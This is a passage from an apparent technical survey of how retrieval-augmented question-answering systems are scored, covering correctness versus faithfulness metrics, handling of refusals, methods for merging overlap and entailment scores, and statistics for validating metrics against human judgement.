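ALCE remained in use after its models became outdated. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counts nine studies that reused it as a benchmark. Newer tests also report correctness and faithfulness separately, though many use language model judges for both.

Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025, *SIGIR 2025*) describe the LiveRAG Challenge, in which 70 teams had two hours to answer 500 new questions. All had to use the same language model and document collection, so the teams differed mainly in how they searched and prompted. A language model judge scored correctness and faithfulness, and people then reviewed the best entries. The two scores ranked the teams differently. *TopClustRAG at SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) reports that its system placed seventh for correctness and second for faithfulness in the first round.

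*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) found a wide gap between completeness and faithfulness in answers from a current model, GPT-5.4. The researchers generated emails for four imaginary workplace projects and had two search agents running the model answer questions about them. Completeness, or how much of the reference's key information an answer covers, was between 0.41 and 0.67, while faithfulness to the retrieved emails was between 0.88 and 0.93.

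Here, low overlap with high entailment mostly reflects omissions. The answers seldom contradicted the references, scoring 0.75 to 0.88 for accuracy against them, but they left much out. Faithfulness scores alone would have shown almost no difference between the two agents, although one was clearly more complete on every project. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so the absolute figures may be generous. The paper also combines these scores into a weighted total.

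Other tests apply two verdicts to each claim. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives a model a written brief about a place and asks about it. Each claim in the answer is then one of four kinds:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the brief | correct reading | misreading |
| From elsewhere | recall | hallucination |

In one answer, the name of the neighbourhood is correct but missing from the brief, so it counts as recall. A figure for the number of transit stations, which the brief doesn't give, counts as hallucination. Under this scheme, the date in (d) would be a correct reading, and the king would be recall if he really opened the bridge and hallucination if he didn't. Unlike scores for whole answers, these counts can distinguish a careful reader with a poor memory from a careless reader with a good one.

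*EVAR* (Liu, Ji and Ping, 2026) also separates unsupported claims from contradicted ones. A model has to identify the culprit in each of 300 crime stories. One set of scores covers its verdict and how well it recovers the motive, method and evidence. Two further rates track the claims that the story doesn't support and those it contradicts. A model could therefore name the right culprit and still score poorly for inventing a clue.

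### Refusals and empty passages

A refusal can score low against both the reference answer and the passage even when it is the best reply. Suppose the search component returns the bridge passage without its first sentence, and the model writes "The passage does not give the date." EM, token F1 and K-Precision are all 0. A strict entailment check would probably label the reply neutral, since a passage rarely states what it leaves out. The refusal would end up in the same group as an invented date.

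Evaluation tools make this mistake in practice. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* found that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. It treats advice and simple arithmetic on supplied figures the same way. This helps explain why it marked down even the answers the author had found clean.

A biomedical study produced the opposite error. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of searching about 40,000 passages from medical abstracts. GPT-4o-mini answered 250 questions with each method and again with no passages. The DeepEval toolkit scored the answers, also using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

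| Run | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five search methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The run without evidence had the highest faithfulness score, 0.978. DeepEval lowered the score only for claims that contradicted the passages, and this run had no passages to contradict. A check that required support would have scored every factual claim in that run 0. Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 an artefact and recommend reading faithfulness alongside relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question.

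Relevancy doesn't measure correctness, though, because a false answer can address a question directly. Refusals may also explain the low relevancy without passages. The study's prompt told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents didn't contain enough evidence. If the run without passages used the same prompt, many of its answers may have been this reply.

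Counting only contradictions also makes the other five scores hard to interpret. Under that rule, (d) would get full marks, because the passage doesn't rule out a royal opening. Unsupported additions are the most common error in question answering, so answers with a faithfulness score of 0.9 under this rule could still contain many of them. Before using a toolkit, an evaluator can check whether it counts only contradictions by giving it an empty passage and an invented claim.

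Evaluations usually handle refusals by detecting them before scoring anything else, as Katsis and colleagues do in MTRAG. In its successor, Rosenthal and colleagues keep MTRAG's rule for scoring refusals and add a separate measure for questions too vague to answer, which they exclude from the other scores. In the LiveRAG scoring scale given in *RAGtifier* (2025), a wrong answer gets -1 for correctness, a refusal gets 0 and a fully correct and relevant answer gets 2, so guessing is risky. The matching scale for faithfulness runs from -1 to 1 and does not define a score for refusals.

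*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) computes one F1 for refusing the unanswerable questions and another for attempting the answerable ones, then averages them. It also gives no credit for a correct answer that the documents don't contain. This suits a product that must rely on its documents, but it treats a correct but unsupported answer the same as a wrong one. High overlap with low entailment would have shown the difference.

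An evaluator who leaves refusals out of the averages should report how many there were. A model that attempted only the ten easiest of a hundred questions could get full marks for both overlap and entailment.

A single reply may also need to answer one part of a question and decline another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* therefore judges each part of its three-part questions separately. Without instructions about how to use the supplied text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the text and to acknowledge anything it didn't cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With that instruction, Llama wrongly withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

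The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, where the text said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered with a flat "no". The judge and the author often disagreed about such answers, which are neither refusals nor obvious inventions. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, 17% of the covered parts in Haiku's answers and 19% in Llama's had an added or exaggerated claim.

### Supported answers that the model may have recalled

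A model can score high on both sides without having used the passage. Wallat and colleagues make this objection to the standard way of checking citations, which tests only whether the cited text supports the statement. They argue that if a model relied on a document, changing the relevant information in it should change the statement or how the model arrives at it. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

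The researchers tested the second condition on Command R+, which Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages. The researchers then took a statement the model had cited a passage for, usually two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for that statement.

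| Passage that received the copied words | Cited for them |
|---|---|
| A random one | 12% |
| One the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A few words without context are no evidence for a claim, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. They are weaker evidence that it had recalled the answers, because Command R+ wrote the answer first and added the citations afterwards. It could have read the answer in the right passage and then chosen citations poorly. The experiment also covers only one model from 2024, and the figures include only cases where the model repeated the original statement, about two thirds of the total. Khan and Bhuyan's later test found a much lower rate for retrieved passages that the model had not cited.

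How much the objection matters depends on the use. To verify a single answer, a person needs a passage that supports it, wherever the model got the answer. Someone who maintains a collection of documents also needs the model to follow corrections. If an editor changed the bridge's date from 1932 to 1934, a model answering from memory would still write "1932". Its scores would have been perfect until the edit, unless a tester had already tried an altered passage.

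## Merging overlap and entailment into one score

Reporting overlap and entailment separately helps an evaluator locate a fault, but it doesn't establish which of two systems is better when each leads on one score. A leaderboard needs a single ranking, and a program that picks the best of several answers needs a single number. Researchers have therefore merged overlap and entailment in several ways. Some merged scores lose little information, because both components compare the same two texts. Others add a correctness score to a faithfulness score, and the total may not show which of the two is low.

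### A fixed order of checks

In 2021, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, in *Q2*, introduced a measure called Q² for chatbots that base their replies on a supplied text. It turns the reply into short questions and tests whether the passage gives the same answers:

1. Mark the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. For each marked phrase, have a language model write questions to which that phrase is the answer.
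3. Answer each question from the reply itself, and discard the question if the result differs from the marked phrase. Also discard questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your", since opinions and small talk need no support.
4. Answer the remaining questions from the passage, using a model that can also return no answer.
5. Compare the two answers to each question, and average the results.

Exact match, entailment and token F1 all have a part in step 5:

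- If the two answers have the same words, the question scores 1.
- If the passage gives no answer, it scores 0.
- Otherwise an NLI model compares them. The premise is the question followed by the passage's answer, and the hypothesis is the question followed by the reply's answer. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction scores 0.
- If the NLI label is neutral, the score is the token F1 of the two answers.

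The merged score therefore uses token F1 only when the NLI model predicts neither entailment nor contradiction. Suppose the question is where the Red Hot Chili Peppers were formed, the reply's answer is "LA" and the passage's answer is "Los Angeles". Token F1 is 0, but an NLI model can predict entailment because both names refer to the same place.

A full-sentence version of bridge answer (d), "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932 by King Haakon VII", might produce these two questions:

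| Question | Answer from the reply | Answer from the passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the Halden Bridge opened? | 1932 | 1932 | 1 |
| Who opened the Halden Bridge? | King Haakon VII | none | 0 |

The average is 0.5. Honovich and colleagues count a reply as unfaithful if it scores 0.5 or less, so this one fails, and the questions show which part lacks support. But if the reply also named the designer correctly, the average would rise to 0.67 and the reply would pass despite the unsupported claim about the king. The score can also miss denials, because "not" is neither a name nor a noun phrase. If the question written for answer (e) leaves out the negation, "1932" matches "1932" and the denial scores 1.

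To test Q², Honovich and colleagues labelled replies from two early chatbots as faithful or unfaithful and took 300 of each. They compared it with a version that always uses token F1 in place of the NLI model, and with an NLI model that reads the whole reply at once.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfaithful replies wrongly accepted | Faithful replies wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 77.3% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
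| Q² without NLI | 73.1% | 9.0% | 44.8% |
| NLI on the whole reply | 65.3% | 16.3% | 53.2% |

The NLI step helped by accepting faithful replies that used different words. It also accepted a few more unfaithful ones, so someone who mainly wants to catch errors might prefer the version without it. On a second set of conversations, where people had rated how well each reply used the supplied text, adding the NLI step raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.39 to 0.46.

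These figures come from replies that the researchers selected by skipping small talk and looking for unfaithful replies that read smoothly. Q² produced no valid question for about 20% of randomly chosen replies, compared with 6% to 8% of the selected ones. For replies without a valid question, it falls back on running the NLI model on the whole reply and scores a neutral label as 0.5. The paper's method section and its experiments section give opposite orders for the premise and hypothesis in this fallback. The order can change the result, so anyone reusing Q² should check the code.

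Small talk can also lower the score of a faithful reply. One chatbot wrote that purple was its favourite colour and that it lies between red and blue, which the passage supported. For the generated question "What is purple?", the reply's answer was "my favorite color", which didn't match the passage. In the later experiment with 544 question-answering responses, Q² agreed with human judgement much less closely than K-Precision did. Q² is also slow, taking one and a half to two hours to score 150 replies on four processors.

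### Learned weights for two scores

Q² has no weights to set, because its rule decides which comparison counts for each question. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, instead let both scores count for every answer and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to learn how much. Their inputs are an entailment score *E*, with the model's answer as premise and the reference answer as hypothesis, and containment match *C*. Both texts include the question. The paper gives these formulas:

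- *z* = *w*₁*E* + *w*₂*C*
- probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An answer passes if the probability is above 0.5, which happens when *z* is above 0. If both weights are positive, *z* is never negative in the first formula as printed, so the formula can reject an answer only when the probability is exactly 0.5. It needs a negative constant, called an intercept. Logistic regression software normally adds one, so it may only be missing from the printed formula.

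Because containment match is either 0 or 1, the formula with an intercept amounts to two thresholds for the entailment score, a lower one for answers that contain the reference and a higher one for the rest. Suppose *w*₁ is 4, *w*₂ is 1.5 and the intercept is −2.5 (invented values, since the paper doesn't report the fitted ones). An answer without the reference string then passes if its entailment score is above 0.625, and an answer with the string passes if its score is above 0.25. "It was not opened in 1932" contains the reference but should have an entailment score near 0, so it fails. If *w*₂ were 3, containment alone would be enough and this answer would pass.

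Balamurali and Cheng learned the weights from 5,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on a new dataset, DIVER-QA, which contains 3,000 answers that five models from 2023 and 2024 gave to 600 questions, 120 from each of five test sets. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority verdict was used. In the table, a Matthews correlation of 0 means no relation to the human verdicts and 1 means full agreement.

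| Evaluator | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.073 |
| BEM | 0.823 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.836 | 0.641 |
| Entailment alone | 0.836 | 0.654 |
| Entailment and containment | 0.845 | 0.660 |

Adding containment match produced about 28 more correct verdicts out of 3,000. The gain is small, and the paper reports no test of whether it could be due to chance. The abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, which doesn't match any accuracy in the paper's main results.

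A small NLI model did about as well as GPT-4o with a fraction of the compute, which is the more useful finding. The comparison is limited, though, because GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit and couldn't reason first. The scorers' ranking also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On Llama 3 8B's answers, GPT-4o reached a Matthews correlation of 0.678, higher than the merged score reached on any model's answers.

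The better evaluators were right more than 90% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 65% to 74% on medical exam questions. Weights learned from general questions may work poorly on medical ones, though the entailment model could also be weaker on them.

Neither input uses an evidence passage, so the merged score measures only correctness.

### Many scores in one model

*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) applies the same kind of merger to more scores, combining about twenty with an Explainable Boosting Machine. This method uses small decision trees to learn a separate curve for each input, then adds up the results, so a user can see how much each input contributed. The inputs included exact match, containment match, ROUGE (which counts shared words and word sequences), a comparison of embeddings, and ratings by a language model judge. Others came from a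 program that turns each text into a graph of things and relations and counts the matching parts, but none came from an NLI model.

The researchers collected 100 human judgements for each of four tasks. The table shows how well the best single score and the merged score correlate with those judgements, along with the weights of three of the groups.

| Task | Best single score | Merged score | Weight of graphs | Weight of ROUGE | Weight of judge |
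|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 | 31% | 30% | 17% |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 | 37% | 17% | 19% |
| Questions about conversations | 0.461 | 0.507 | 24% | 30% | 15% |
| Summaries of conversations | 0.578 | 0.581 | 43% | 11% | 26% |

Merging the scores gives a large gain only on long answers. It can't add much when one score is already close to human judgement, as the judge's score was on short answers. On long answers, each score may capture something that the others miss.

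The size of that gain is uncertain, however. Malin and colleagues tested the merged score on answers held out of training, but their single-score figures repeat those from their earlier tables for each task, so the two columns may describe different answers. They don't give the size of the held-out subset, but it must have been smaller than 100. If it had 20 answers, a 95% confidence interval around 0.795 would run from about 0.54 to 0.92, which includes the single-score result of 0.659.

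The weights are also hard to explain. The graph group got the largest weight on both short and long answers, although none of its scores had a correlation above 0.26 with human judgement on either. This may be because the group contains about a dozen closely related scores. Some of the weight may also be due to chance, since there were so few judgements to learn from.

For short and long answers, the annotators compared the model's answer with a reference answer and treated the reference as true even if it was out of date. In those two tasks, the paper uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the reference. A merged score of 0.795 is therefore not evidence that the method would detect an unsupported addition to an answer.

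### Weights chosen without human labels

Human judgements are expensive, and some researchers set the weights without them. Indrehus, Vannebo and Pop (2025), in *SemQA*, score automated fact-checkers that collect their evidence as questions and answers. The test set supplies reference questions and answers for each claim. A program pairs each reference question with a generated one and measures how similar their embeddings are. For the paired questions, an NLI model tests whether either answer entails the other, and the higher of the two scores counts. The total is:

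SemQA = *α* × question score + (1 − *α*) × answer score

The default for *α* is 0.5. Indrehus and colleagues tried other values on 200 claims, looking for high correlation with existing automatic scores, and then used 0.8. The highest correlations were with a score that compares only the words of the questions, which probably explains the large weight for questions. With *α* at 0.8, a fact-checker that asked the right questions but got every answer wrong could still score 0.8.

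The answer score can overstate entailment between unrelated answers because the program discards the neutral label and rescales the entailment and contradiction probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an NLI model gives two unrelated answers a probability of 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. The entailment score then becomes 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67. Unsupported content usually gets a neutral label, so discarding that label removes the most important information for testing faithfulness.

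SemQA recognises some rewordings that word overlap misses. For a claim that US tax revenue rose after the 2017 tax cuts, the reference answers and the generated answers both described a fall, but in different words. SemQA scored the evidence at 0.69, while a word-overlap measure scored it at 0.36. SemQA took about 1.5 seconds per claim, compared with 7.4 seconds for a scorer based on a language model.

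### Partial credit from entailment

SemQA keeps only the higher of the two entailment scores, so it treats vague answers and overly specific ones alike. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, distinguish the two. They use GPT-3.5 to turn the model's answer and the reference into full statements and test entailment in both directions, which sorts answers into four classes. The table shows how many of the human-judged answers from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* they placed in each class.

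| Answer entails reference | Reference entails answer | Class | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | more specific | 514 | 168 |
| yes | yes | equivalent | 10,061 | 7,890 |
| no | yes | more general | 1,000 | 460 |
| no | no | wrong | 3,470 | 1,172 |

Answers that were more specific or more general than the reference made up about 10% of the total on Natural Questions and 6.5% on TriviaQA. A test that accepts only equivalent answers would reject them all, although people often accept them. For a question about where the body best absorbs iron, the reference was "in the duodenum" and a model answered "the small intestine". The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the model's answer is more general, and the human judge accepted it.

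Yao and Barbosa count the first three classes as correct. On GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions, this rule agreed with the human verdict 90.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for word matching and 96.6% for a second person.

For the more general answers, they also propose partial marks based on how much reasoning separates the answer from the reference. One question asks where the television show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed. The reference is "Oak Island", and a model might answer "Nova Scotia, Canada". GPT-3.5 writes out the reasoning from one to the other:

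1. The show is filmed on Oak Island.
2. Oak Island is in Nova Scotia, Canada.
3. The show is therefore filmed in Nova Scotia, Canada.

One scoring rule subtracts 10 points for each step, 3 for each added fact and 5 for each assumption. Line 2 is an added fact, so this answer scores −33 if all three lines count as steps. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 rates the difficulty of the reasoning on a five-point scale.

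Yao and Barbosa measured how often each scoring method ranked an answer that people accepted above one they rejected. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The reasoning-based scores reached 0.91, whichever rule they used. GPT-3.5 reached 0.88 when it rated answers without writing out the reasoning, and token F1 reached 0.78. The Nova Scotia answer gets zero for word overlap, but a reasoning-based score shows that it is one geographical fact away from the reference.

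Giving extra credit to more specific answers is riskier. On TriviaQA, the odds of people accepting a more specific answer were about a sixth of those for an equivalent one. Extra detail can be wrong, and it can't be checked against the reference, so answer (d) would get a bonus just for mentioning King Haakon.

Adding entailment to an evaluator that already worked well improved it only slightly. Yao and Barbosa trained a Llama 2 model to judge answers, and its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 92.6% when they gave it the entailment result as well. Their untrained entailment method reached 90.2% on the same questions.

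### Adding overlap or penalising it

So far, more overlap has always meant a higher score. Whether it should depends on which texts overlap and what the output is for.

Huang, Chan and Ji (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, add overlap. Their program receives a claim and a piece of evidence, writes several possible corrections and keeps the one with the highest total:

score = entailment of the correction by the evidence + ROUGE-1 between the correction and the original claim

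The combined score adds ROUGE-1 to an entailment score. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the correction shares with the claim, and the entailment score comes from DocNLI, a model that can take a whole document as premise. The overlap term keeps the correction close to the claim it is meant to repair. Without it, any statement that followed from the evidence could score highest, even one about something else. For a claim that the series *Fuller House* won't air on Netflix, the correction "Fuller House airs on Netflix" scored 0.7222 for entailment and 0.7143 for overlap, a total of 1.44.

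The original claim is also a candidate, in case it needs no correction. It starts with 1 point because it overlaps completely with itself. In the *Fuller House* example, the program would keep the false claim if its entailment score were above 0.44. Adding overlap makes it more important that the entailment model gives false claims low scores. Huang and colleagues examined 50 failed corrections and traced most of them to DocNLI. One claim placed a process in the cell's anaphase, while the evidence placed it in mitosis as a whole. The program kept the wrong word because DocNLI had scored the right correction too low.

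Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, penalise overlap. They use language models to rewrite sentences from fact-checking articles so that each makes sense on its own. "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". Each rewrite receives this score, which they average over all rewrites:

score = *E* × (1 − *O*)

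Here *E* is the probability that the rewrite entails the original sentence, and *O* is the share of the rewrite's words that occur in the original. *O* is K-Precision computed against the original sentence instead of the passage. Four of the 11 words in the Zelenskyy sentence are in the original, so *O* is 0.36. If *E* were 0.95, the score would be 0.60. An unchanged copy would have an *E* near 1, but its *O* would be 1, so its score would be 0.

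The penalty is there because an NLI model gives a high score to a copy of the original sentence, even though a model that copies hasn't done the task. Qwen3-14B had the highest average entailment in the study, 0.91, but a final score of only 0.03, so it had mostly made minimal edits. Llama 3.3 70B had lower entailment, 0.67, but the highest final score, 0.21. Llama's rewrites were also easier to find with a search engine. On a scale where 1 means that a relevant sentence always comes first, the original sentences scored 0.43, Qwen3-14B's rewrites 0.46 and Llama's 0.59. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that the penalty is unfair when the original needs no change because it already makes sense alone.

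Their entailment test also runs in the opposite direction from a faithfulness test. It checks that the rewrite keeps what the original sentence says, but not that the additions are right. For example, a rewrite that names the wrong president would still entail "He took office in 2019".

Neither formula is safe for answers to questions when overlap is measured against the evidence passage. The table applies both to the bridge answers, using invented entailment scores with the passage as the premise.

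| Model answer | Entailment | K-Precision | Average of the two | Entailment × (1 − K-Precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "1932" | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| (b) "The bridge was opened in 1932." | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| (c) "1871" | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| (d) "It was opened in 1932 by King Haakon VII." | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| (e) "It was not opened in 1932." | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

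Averaging the two scores puts answer (c), which has the wrong date, just above a threshold of 0.5, although the entailment model rejected it. Penalising overlap is worse, because it gives both faithful answers 0 and ranks the answer with the king first. A faithful answer may copy the passage or reword it, so overlap with the passage shouldn't count for or against it once a good entailment score is available.

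Adding overlap to the entailment score makes more sense when the output should resemble the text it is compared with, as a correction should resemble the claim and a short answer should resemble the reference. Penalizing overlap suits tasks where copying is a failure, such as rewriting or paraphrasing. A penalty can also help expose an NLI model that labels anything with matching words as entailed, but reporting overlap separately would do that without lowering the scores of good quotations.

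### One number or two

A single score makes systems easy to rank, and a developer can use it to choose between prompts or to select the best of several answers. But different faults can produce the same score. Suppose an evaluator averages containment match against the reference with entailment by the passage. Answer (d) gets 1 for containment and 0.06 for entailment, an average of 0.53. "It was designed by Ingrid Moe" gets 0 and, say, 0.98, an average of 0.49. The averages are almost equal, although answer (d) has an unsupported addition and the other answer doesn't address the question. The first fault needs a stricter prompt, while the second might come from the model misreading the question.

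Taking the lower of the two scores instead of their average keeps a high score from making up for a low one. Both of these answers would then fail, with scores of 0.06 and 0. This suits a product whose answers must be both correct and supported by the evidence, but the combined score still doesn't show which requirement an answer failed.

The weights can also determine which system ranks higher. In the *Attributed Question Answering* results, the system that searched before answering had an EM of 41.1 and an AutoAIS score of 66.3, while the one that gave an answer and a page address from memory had 50.1 and 41.5. With equal weights, the searching system leads by 53.7 to 45.8, and it stays ahead until EM receives more than about 73% of the weight. If the evaluator gave EM 80%, as SemQA does for its question score, the system that relied on memory would lead by 48.4 to 46.1.

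Learned weights are less arbitrary, but they reflect the annotators' preferences. If annotators judged agreement with a reference, the weights will favour correctness, even if the evaluator calls the result a faithfulness score. Learning weights for faithfulness requires labels from annotators who have read the evidence passage.

Such weights may also stop working when the answer length or the entailment model changes. Malin and colleagues' method gave ROUGE 30% of the weight on short answers and 17% on long ones. If the old entailment model gave most supported answers 0.7 and a new one gives them 0.98, a weight and threshold fitted to the old scores no longer have the same effect, even on the same task. The evaluator then needs to fit them again, using human judgements of answers similar to those being tested.

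Merging scores is least risky when they all serve a single comparison. Q², for example, uses exact match, entailment and token F1 to decide whether two answers to the same question agree. When the scores measure different things, an evaluator who needs a total can fix the weights before seeing the results and publish the separate scores alongside the total. Recomputing the ranking with a range of weights then shows whether the choice of weights affects which system ranks first.

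## Testing the scores against human judgement

An evaluator needs human-judged answers to fit weights, choose a threshold or decide whether to trust a score. A validation study collects those judgements and measures how well each score agrees with them. The result depends on the annotators' instructions, the mix of answers and the statistic used, so the same score can do well in one study and badly in another.

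### What the annotators see and do

*ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for building and testing RAG systems, gives an unusually full account of such a study. The package includes its own version of RAGAS, and the researchers tested its verdicts as follows:

1. They wrote 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini answered each one from five retrieved passages.
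2. The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, split the answers into 383 statements.
3. Two annotators marked each statement as supported or unsupported by the passages. Their instructions allowed paraphrase and told them to ignore whether a statement was true in general.
4. The annotators worked separately, without outside sources or AI tools, and did not see the judge's verdicts.
5. The researchers compared the annotators with each other, then compared the judge with each annotator.

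In the second step, the annotators saw only the statements that the judge had extracted, so they could not tell when it had missed a claim. If the judge had missed the claim about King Haakon in answer (d), the remaining statement would have passed and the study would have recorded no error.

When annotators disagree, a study needs a rule for the final label. Many studies take the majority of three. For one of its collections of summaries, *TRUE* uses a stricter rule and counts a summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it the top mark, so a summary that only two of them accept is labelled unfaithful. The agreement between annotators before they settle their differences is also worth reporting, because it shows whether the instructions were clear and how much a score could measurably improve. Once a score agrees with one annotator about as well as a second annotator does, there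 is little room for measurable improvement.

An evaluator should choose the threshold on different answers from those used for the final test. Where a collection has separate development and test sets, *TRUE* chooses the threshold that maximises √(share of unfaithful texts rejected × share of faithful texts accepted) on the development set, then measures accuracy on the test set. With fewer labels, an evaluator can use cross-validation, as Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) did in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They divided their answers into three parts, chose a threshold on two and applied it to the third, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. For one word-overlap score, agreement with people was 0.40 with a threshold tuned on the test answers themselves and 0.35 with cross-validation.

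The study also has to compare scores with human judgements at the right level, whether that is whole systems or single answers. In Bohnet and colleagues' work, AutoAIS ranked systems almost exactly as raters did, but was less reliable on single questions. *TRUE* argues for testing individual texts, because a correlation across systems doesn't show how often a score lets an unfaithful text through. That rate matters to anyone who uses the score to block bad answers. Someone who only wants to rank systems can tolerate more errors on single answers, as long as the errors don't favour one system.

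### Measures of agreement

Sort the answers into four groups: *A* faithful answers that the score accepts, *B* unfaithful answers that it wrongly accepts, *C* faithful answers that it wrongly rejects, and *D* unfaithful answers that it rejects. Let *n* be the total. Accuracy is (*A* + *D*) / *n*, and the other common statistics are these:

- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most that is possible. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Here *p*ₑ = [(*A* + *C*)(*A* + *B*) + (*B* + *D*)(*C* + *D*)] / *n*².
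- **Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no labels: (*AD* − *BC*) / √[(*A* + *B*)(*C* + *D*)(*A* + *C*)(*B* + *D*)].
- **Area under the ROC curve (AUC)** is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- **Spearman's rank correlation** compares two orderings of the same answers. If *d* is the difference between an answer's two ranks and there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

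Suppose people judge 85 of 100 answers faithful. One checker accepts all 100. Another accepts 75 of the 85 faithful answers and rejects 10 of the 15 unfaithful ones.

| | Accepts everything | Accepts 80, rejects 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.48 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.49 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

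The first checker is 85% accurate because it gives every answer the same label. Its chance agreement is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, which equals its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The second checker's observed agreement is also 0.85, but its chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

Gwet's AC1, in the last row, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the two raters accept. This estimate shrinks as one label becomes more common, so AC1 stays high when nearly every answer is faithful. In this example, the useless checker gets the highest AC1.

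Lopsided labels also lower the highest rank correlation a score can reach. A yes-or-no label ties all the faithful answers, and a score that gives every answer a different value can't reproduce that tie. If half the answers are faithful, the correlation is at most about 0.87, even when the score ranks every faithful answer above every unfaithful one. If 85% are faithful, the maximum is about 0.62. Correlations from test sets with different shares of errors are therefore not comparable.

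The statements in the *ragR* study were nearly all supported, which makes it a real example of lopsided labels:

| Document | Two annotators: agreement | Kappa | Judge and annotators: agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 95.4% | 0.60 | 90.1% | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Policy brief | 95.4% | 0.62 | 93.1% | -0.01 | 0.93 |
| *Alice* | 96.1% | 0.75 | 90.3% | 0.30 | 0.89 |

*ragR* describes the judge's agreement with the annotators as very strong and attributes the low kappas to the small number of unsupported statements. That doesn't fully explain them, because the two annotators labelled the same set and their kappas with each other were between 0.60 and 0.75. The annotators often flagged the same statements as unsupported, while the judge mostly flagged different ones. The study is good evidence that the judge accepts most supported statements, but it gives little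 reason to rely on the judge to find unsupported ones.

Rating scales can have the same problem. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the mean was 4.78. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that works for several raters and for scales, was 0.01. The paper attributes this to the lack of variation in the ratings, and the same annotators reached 0.50 on relevance, where the ratings varied more. The low alpha still means that they did not agree on which answers deserved less than full marks. The sample needs more unfaithful answers, because changing the formula cannot fix this.

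### From *TRUE* to LLM-AggreFact

*TRUE* was an early large comparison of overlap, entailment and question-based scores. It used 11 existing collections of news summaries, chatbot replies, claims about Wikipedia and paraphrases, all of which people had compared with a source. It converted the labels for each text into a single verdict on whether the whole text was faithful to its source. *TRUE* reported AUC because this measure tests a score on individual texts without requiring a threshold. AUC also doesn't depend on the share of faithful texts, which ranged from 10.2% to 81.6% across the collections. The AUC figures here are averages over nine collections, multiplied by 100, and leave out two that overlap with SummaC's training data.

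| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Token F1 with the source | 63.8 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 |
| Q² | 80.7 |
| SummaC | 81.4 |
| T5-11B entailment model | 81.5 |
| Average of the last three scores | 86.0 |

Token F1 here compares each text with its source, as Knowledge-F1 does, so the result doesn't show how well token F1 works when it compares a text with a reference answer. The three best scores made partly different mistakes, and averaging them helped mostly where two were right and one was wrong.

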